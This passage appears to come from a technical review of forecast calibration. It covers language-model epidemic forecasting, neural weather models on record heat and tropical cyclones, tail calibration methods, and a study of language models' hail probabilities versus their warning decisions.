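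This study measured calibration, unlike most of the studies of language models. GABLE's 95% intervals covered 96.2% of outcomes, while those of the other methods covered between 71.2% and 82.7%. Each method made 52 forecasts, from 13 starting weeks at four horizons, so GABLE's intervals covered 50 outcomes and the others' covered 37 to 43. These results are encouraging, but they are much weaker evidence than 52 independent forecasts would be, because the forecasts overlap and are for only 16 different weeks of a single wave in one country.

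The intervals come from 100 random runs of the epidemic model, not from any confidence the language model stated. They describe the combined system. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that future work should carry uncertainty about behaviour through to the forecasts. A different language model would have produced different contacts and perhaps different coverage.

GABLE's largest errors were in forecasts that began in the weeks of 12 and 26 October, just before the second lockdown. These forecasts assumed that existing policies would continue, so knowledge of how people respond to a lockdown could not improve them. They projected 51% and 38% more contacts than GABLE later estimated when given the actual policies.

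The outcomes all date from years before the language models were released. Mao and colleagues reduced the risk of leakage by removing dates and describing the disease only as a respiratory infection with fever. In a separate check, they told the model which historical episode it was simulating, and the results hardly changed. The small change is reassuring, but it would also occur if the model had recognised the episode from the sequence of policies. Mao and colleagues accept that they can't rule out leakage and that GABLE needs a test on a new epidemic.

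### Live forecasts in 2025–26

Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*, avoided leakage by forecasting live during the 2025–26 season in the United States. Their system has a language model write a forecasting program, tests the program on past data, and keeps revising the most promising versions. It produced varied models for influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), which the researchers combined into ensembles. CDC (2026) lists Google_SAI-FluEns, which may come from this project, among the live influenza forecasts for 14 February.

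The approach builds on *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025), in which a similar system from Google generated 14 forecasting strategies that beat the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's ensemble on weighted interval score (WIS). That test was done retrospectively on the 2024–25 season, so the live test is a considerable advance.

In both projects, the language model writes the software that makes the forecasts. Good coverage would show that a language model can build a calibrated statistical model, but not whether the language model's own probabilities are calibrated. The risk of overfitting is also different, because a system that tries thousands of programs on a few past seasons may pick one whose intervals suit those seasons by chance. Results from a new season are therefore especially important.

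No published study seems to have fine-tuned a language model on one or more epidemic seasons and then measured its calibration on a later one. The PandemicLLM study comes closest, but Du and colleagues report accuracy above confidence thresholds, not calibration error, and the original test covers only part of one winter.

The data for such a study exist. A developer could fine-tune a model on influenza admissions up to the 2023–24 season, use 2024–25 to fit a temperature or widen the intervals, and test the finished system on 2025–26, although the test would cover only one season. The inputs for each week should be the counts as first published, which some archives preserve. The results should show coverage separately for periods of rising and falling admissions and include the live FluSight ensemble as a comparison.

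## Rare weather events

Most of the evidence on forecasting rare weather comes from neural weather models, not language models. A neural weather model takes numbers that describe the current atmosphere and predicts its state some hours later, repeating this until it reaches the forecast date. The evidence is relevant to language models because both kinds of model have to learn about extremes from very few cases. Weather also allows better-controlled experiments, since researchers know which storms are in the training data and can remove some.

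Most of these models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's weather that combines past observations with a physics-based model. The training data usually starts in 1979. A once-in-a-century heat wave has a 67% chance of never occurring in a given place in 40 years of data.

### Extremes missing from the training data

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained several copies of the weather model FourCastNet on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. One copy was trained on all the data. For the others, the researchers removed tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the strongest, either worldwide or from one ocean basin (the North Atlantic or the western Pacific). They then tested every copy on Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

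All the copies of the model were about equally accurate on global weather, so an ordinary benchmark would not have revealed the gap in their training. But without strong cyclones in its training data, the model could not forecast the Category 5 storms accurately. It showed some promise in forecasting strong storms in one region after learning from strong storms in another.

In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) ran 50,000 simulations to find the true frequency of rare heat waves in a simulated climate. They trained a neural network on 100 simulated years. The summers it generated had the wrong frequency of heat waves, even for those that occur about once a decade, which should appear about ten times in the training data.

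The network was badly calibrated, but its forecasts were still good at distinguishing simulations that were heading towards a heat wave from those that weren't. The researchers used the forecasts to copy simulations that seemed likely to produce one and drop others, then corrected the probabilities to account for this selection. With only 400 simulations at a time, they got accurate frequencies for heat waves as rare as once in 50,000 years.

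### Record heat, cold and wind

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026; preprint August 2025) reported the main negative result on weather records. It compared three neural models with HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The neural models underestimated both how often records were broken and by how much, and their errors grew with that margin.

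Two studies from October 2026 reached a more favourable conclusion. Both tested ensembles, which give probabilities by producing many forecasts of the same day. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two of Google's models with IFS, the European Centre's physics-based ensemble. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) compared four neural ensembles with IFS on a coarser grid.

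| Study | Neural models | Physics-based rival | Records | Main scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FuXi (single forecasts) | HRES (single forecast) | Heat, cold and wind beyond the 1979–2017 extremes | Errors on records that occurred; how often models forecast records |
| Wessel and colleagues | WeatherNext 2, WeatherGen (ensembles) | IFS (ensemble) | Heat over land in 2022, beyond the 1979–2017 extremes | Brier score and threshold-weighted CRPS on all cases |
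| Van Velthoven and colleagues | WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, GenCast-mini (ensembles) | IFS (ensemble) | Heat, cold and wind over land in 2022, beyond the 1979–2021 extremes | Brier score and threshold-weighted CRPS on all cases |

Wessel and colleagues found that, for forecasts three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for record heat by 24% over IFS, and WeatherGen by 21%. EMOS, a standard statistical correction of IFS, improved it by 14%. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of records were hotter than all 50 of IFS's forecasts, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2.

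Van Velthoven and colleagues found that all four neural ensembles beat IFS on record heat and cold at every lead time from two to ten days. Three also beat it on record wind, but GenCast-mini, a deliberately small model, did worse than IFS. For heat two days ahead, weighted CRPS improved by 18% to 34% at the old record and by 55% to 62% at two local standard deviations beyond it. However, only 28 observations in the dataset were that extreme, and some probably came from the same heat wave.

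### How both results can be right

Neural models that give a single forecast usually learn by minimising squared error, which favours the average of the possible outcomes, and this average is less extreme than many of those outcomes. HRES instead simulates one possible future, so it doesn't weaken extremes by averaging.

Suppose two forecasters have the same information about temperature, measured in standard deviations from normal. The first one's forecasts vary as much as actual temperatures and have a correlation of 0.8 with them. The second multiplies each of those forecasts by 0.8, which gives the lowest average squared error. If temperatures and forecasts follow normal distributions, the results are:

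| Forecaster | Squared error, all days | Squared error, days at +3 | Days forecast above +3, per actual day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full strength | 0.40 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Multiplied by 0.8 | 0.36 | 1.40 | 0.07 |

The second forecaster is slightly better overall but much worse on the hottest days, and almost never forecasts an extreme. Yet dividing the second set of forecasts by 0.8 gives the first set.

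Real forecasts show much the same pattern. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared HRES with three neural models that give single forecasts. These are their results for record heat in 2022:

| Model | Records missed | Record forecasts that were false alarms | Records forecast per actual record |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
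| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES generally did best when Biegert and colleagues scored only the cases in which a record was broken, but scoring only those cases rewards forecasts that exaggerate (the forecaster's dilemma). On a weighted squared error that counts every case, HRES was worse than all three neural models at longer lead times. This score, however, penalizes false alarms more than equally large misses. If a forecast is 2 degrees above the record and the temperature ends up 2 degrees below it, the penalty is 12, while the penalty for the opposite error is 4. City officials who worry more about missed heat waves than needless warnings would want a score that penalizes misses more.

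The researchers also split the weighted error into miscalibration and discrimination. Most of the difference in error between models came from miscalibration. Discrimination was similar across the models, though Pangu-Weather's was the weakest. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) recalibrates all the forecasts in the same way before comparing them. After recalibration, neural models, particularly GraphCast and FuXi, were the most informative about extremes in most settings.

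Ensembles avoid the problem of comparing an average with a single simulation, but they can still score better mostly because of ordinary days. In Van Velthoven and colleagues' test of record heat forecasts two days ahead, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain over IFS came from cases where no record occurred. It gave records less probability in those cases, which helps avoid false alarms. When records did occur, its full forecast distribution scored 3% worse than IFS's. For cold far beyond the old record, however, all four neural ensembles scored better than IFS on the extremes that occurred.

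The results also depend on the reference data. Wessel and colleagues mainly judged forecasts against the starting conditions of HRES, which were also used to fine-tune the Google models. ERA5 contains about 623,000 cases of record heat in 2022 and the HRES data about 796,000, but only 317,000 are in both. Against ERA5, the neural models lost much of their advantage, and IFS had the better Brier score for records at some times of day. Against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the neural models again did better, with Brier scores for records 7% to 19% better than IFS's.

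The evidence now favours neural ensembles for forecasting record heat. It doesn't show that they can forecast conditions unlike anything in their training data, because a record in one city may be ordinary weather in another. Removing strong cyclones worldwide from the training data was a stricter test, because it left no examples from any region. Zhang and colleagues are now testing probabilistic models too, according to Physics World.

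### Calibration in the tail

A forecaster has tail calibration if its forecasts are reliable for extreme outcomes in particular. Let $F_i(z)$ be the forecast probability that outcome $y_i$ is at most $z$, and let $t$ be a high threshold. The number of outcomes above $t$ should match the total probability the forecasts gave them:

$$\frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}(y_i>t)}{\sum_i [1-F_i(t)]} \approx 1$$

The severity of those outcomes should match too. If a model gives a 10% chance of more than 40°C and a 2% chance of more than 42°C, then a fifth of the days above 40°C should also be above 42°C. In general, for outcomes above the threshold, the values

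$$u_i = \frac{F_i(y_i)-F_i(t)}{1-F_i(t)}$$

should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

A model can fail this test and still look calibrated overall. Suppose it forecasts normal distributions with the right mean and variance, but the actual outcomes have heavier tails (a $t$ distribution with five degrees of freedom). Its 95% intervals cover 94.7% of outcomes, but about five outcomes in 1,000 exceed the level to which it assigns a 1-in-1,000 chance of being exceeded.

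EMOS had the opposite problem in Wessel and colleagues' study. It predicted about 39% more heat records than occurred, even though it was well calibrated over all temperatures, probably because the tails of its normal distributions were too heavy. For uncorrected IFS, 48% more records occurred than it forecast. WeatherNext 2 predicted the number of records to within about 3%, and its forecasts of their severity were also close to calibrated.

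That result may not hold for more extreme events. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that, at two standard deviations beyond the old record, WeatherNext 2 predicted 0.68 times as many heat extremes as occurred, while IFS predicted 8.3 times as many. These ratios are very uncertain because there were only 28 observed cases. Some of IFS's excess may also come from comparing it with ERA5, whose climate differs from that of IFS.

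Ordinary training does little to correct errors in the tail because extremes contribute so little to the average score. One remedy is to add the threshold-weighted CRPS to the training loss, which gives the tail more weight but remains a proper score. Another is to penalise the gap between the predicted and observed number of extremes directly:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CRPS} + \lambda\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}[1-F_i(t)] - \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}(y_i>t)\right)^2$$

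Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The CRPS term is needed because a model could avoid the penalty by always predicting the base rate. The penalty is noisy because many training batches contain no extremes and so push the probabilities down. A large $\lambda$ may also make ordinary forecasts worse.

Heat forecasts may not need this, since WeatherNext 2 was close to tail calibration at the record threshold after training on ordinary CRPS. Training on more extreme events addresses the shortage of examples directly. In a 2026 press release on Zhang and colleagues' study, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology recommends adding simulated extreme events to the training data and using training methods from extreme value statistics.

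### Tropical cyclones

In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues tested neural ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones with winds of at least 64 knots. For 125 storms from 2021 to 2023, they used GenCast and FourCastNet 3, both trained only on ERA5. For 53 storms from 2025, they used FGN (the model behind WeatherNext 2) and a version of GenCast fine-tuned on the European Centre's operational data. Each forecast covered 15 days and had about 50 members.

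The researchers turned the members' predicted positions into a probability map and scored the density at the storm's actual position, which is a form of log score. In 2025, FGN beat IFS on about 90% of the 41 storms with enough data, and GenCast beat it on 78%. For the earlier storms, GenCast beat IFS on 68% and FourCastNet 3 beat it on 58%. The score counts only members in which the tracking software found the storm. But on TCBench, a benchmark cited by Chalumeau and colleagues, an American physics-based ensemble predicted tracks better than the neural ensembles did.

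Better track forecasts did not come with accurate intensity forecasts. FGN and GenCast tended to underestimate peak winds at short and intermediate lead times, while IFS stayed within 10% of the reference on average. Even after fine-tuning, FGN and GenCast produced storms about as intense as those in ERA5, which underestimates cyclone winds. This suggests that the original training data still influenced the models, though the study can't prove it.

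The spread of the forecasts was also wrong. If an ensemble of 49 forecasts is calibrated, the actual wind speed is equally likely to fall in any of the 50 positions below, between or above them. At intermediate lead times, the actual speed fell outside the range of the FGN and GenCast ensembles too often, and more often above it than below, so their forecasts were too narrow and too low. The IFS forecasts were too widely spread.

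The storms were more realistic in how wind speed related to central pressure. In real cyclones, stronger winds go with lower central pressure. To test this relationship separately from intensity, Chalumeau and colleagues replaced each wind speed and pressure with its rank. The correlation between the ranks was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the reference data. FGN came this close even though its training scores each variable and location separately and never rewards a realistic combination.

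Every storm in the test was a known cyclone, so the results can't show whether the models give the right probability that a cyclone will form. Hybrid systems may help with forecasting intensity. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that steer a physics-based model towards a neural model's large-scale forecast, while the physics-based model still produces the local detail and extremes.

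### Hail warnings from language models

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested language models using HailFinder, an expert-built statistical model of severe weather that links 56 variables. For each case, they described seven atmospheric conditions in words and asked the language models for the probability of significant or severe hail in the Denver area. They also asked whether to issue a warning, given the costs of a false alarm and a missed event. The two costs always added up to 10, and the lowest probability that justified a warning ranged from 10% to 90%.

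HailFinder supplies the correct probability for each case, so errors in a language model's stated probability can be separated from decisions that contradict it. Suppose the correct probability is 30%, a false alarm has a loss of 2 and a missed event has a loss of 8. The expected loss is $0.7 \times 2 = 1.4$ for warning and $0.3 \times 8 = 2.4$ for not warning. A model that states 10% should not warn, by its own estimate, and following that estimate would raise the expected loss by 1.0. If it warns anyway, its decision is right but contradicts its stated probability. The study calls the avoidable loss regret and divides it by the largest possible loss, here 8.

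The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning on 3,000 cases and tested them on 500 others. One copy was rewarded for accurate probabilities, another for good decisions, and a third for accurate probabilities on half of its examples and good decisions on the other half. A fourth had to state an accurate probability and then make a decision consistent with it. The table shows the changes from the original model, with improvements as negative numbers.

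| Reward | Squared error of probability | Regret, separate conversations | Regret, same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | −0.130 | −0.024 | −0.111 |
| Decision | −0.024 | −0.184 | −0.032 |
| Each on half the examples | −0.137 | −0.159 | −0.123 |
| Probability, then consistent decision | −0.137 | −0.008 | −0.122 |

The squared error fell by 0.137, so the original probabilities must have been very poor, with a typical error of at least 37 percentage points. Training on probabilities corrected much of this error but barely improved decisions made in a separate conversation, and the share of those decisions that matched the stated probability fell by 16 percentage points. Training on decisions greatly improved the warnings but did little to improve the probabilities.

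A second model, Llama 3.1 8B, also made better decisions after training on decisions. After training on probabilities alone, its regret rose in both formats. The size of that increase is doubtful, because the reported accuracy of its probabilities differs between the formats even though the prompt was the same.

Good stated probabilities therefore don't show that a model will issue warnings sensibly. It is safer to take the probability from the model and apply the cost threshold outside it, or at least to keep the probability in the model's context when it decides. Stronger models may need this less. On a simpler task with made-up data, GPT-5.5's decisions matched the probabilities it stated in separate conversations 98.4% of the time when it reasoned first, and 87% when it did not.

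The test provides little evidence about rare events. The correct answers came from HailFinder, not from observed hail, and the study doesn't report how often hail was likely. No decision depended on a probability below 10%, so a model could confuse 1% with 0.1% and still make every choice correctly. The squared-error reward would hardly penalise that mistake either. Training on exact probabilities also avoids the main difficulty with real rare events, which is that forecasters see only whether hail fell.
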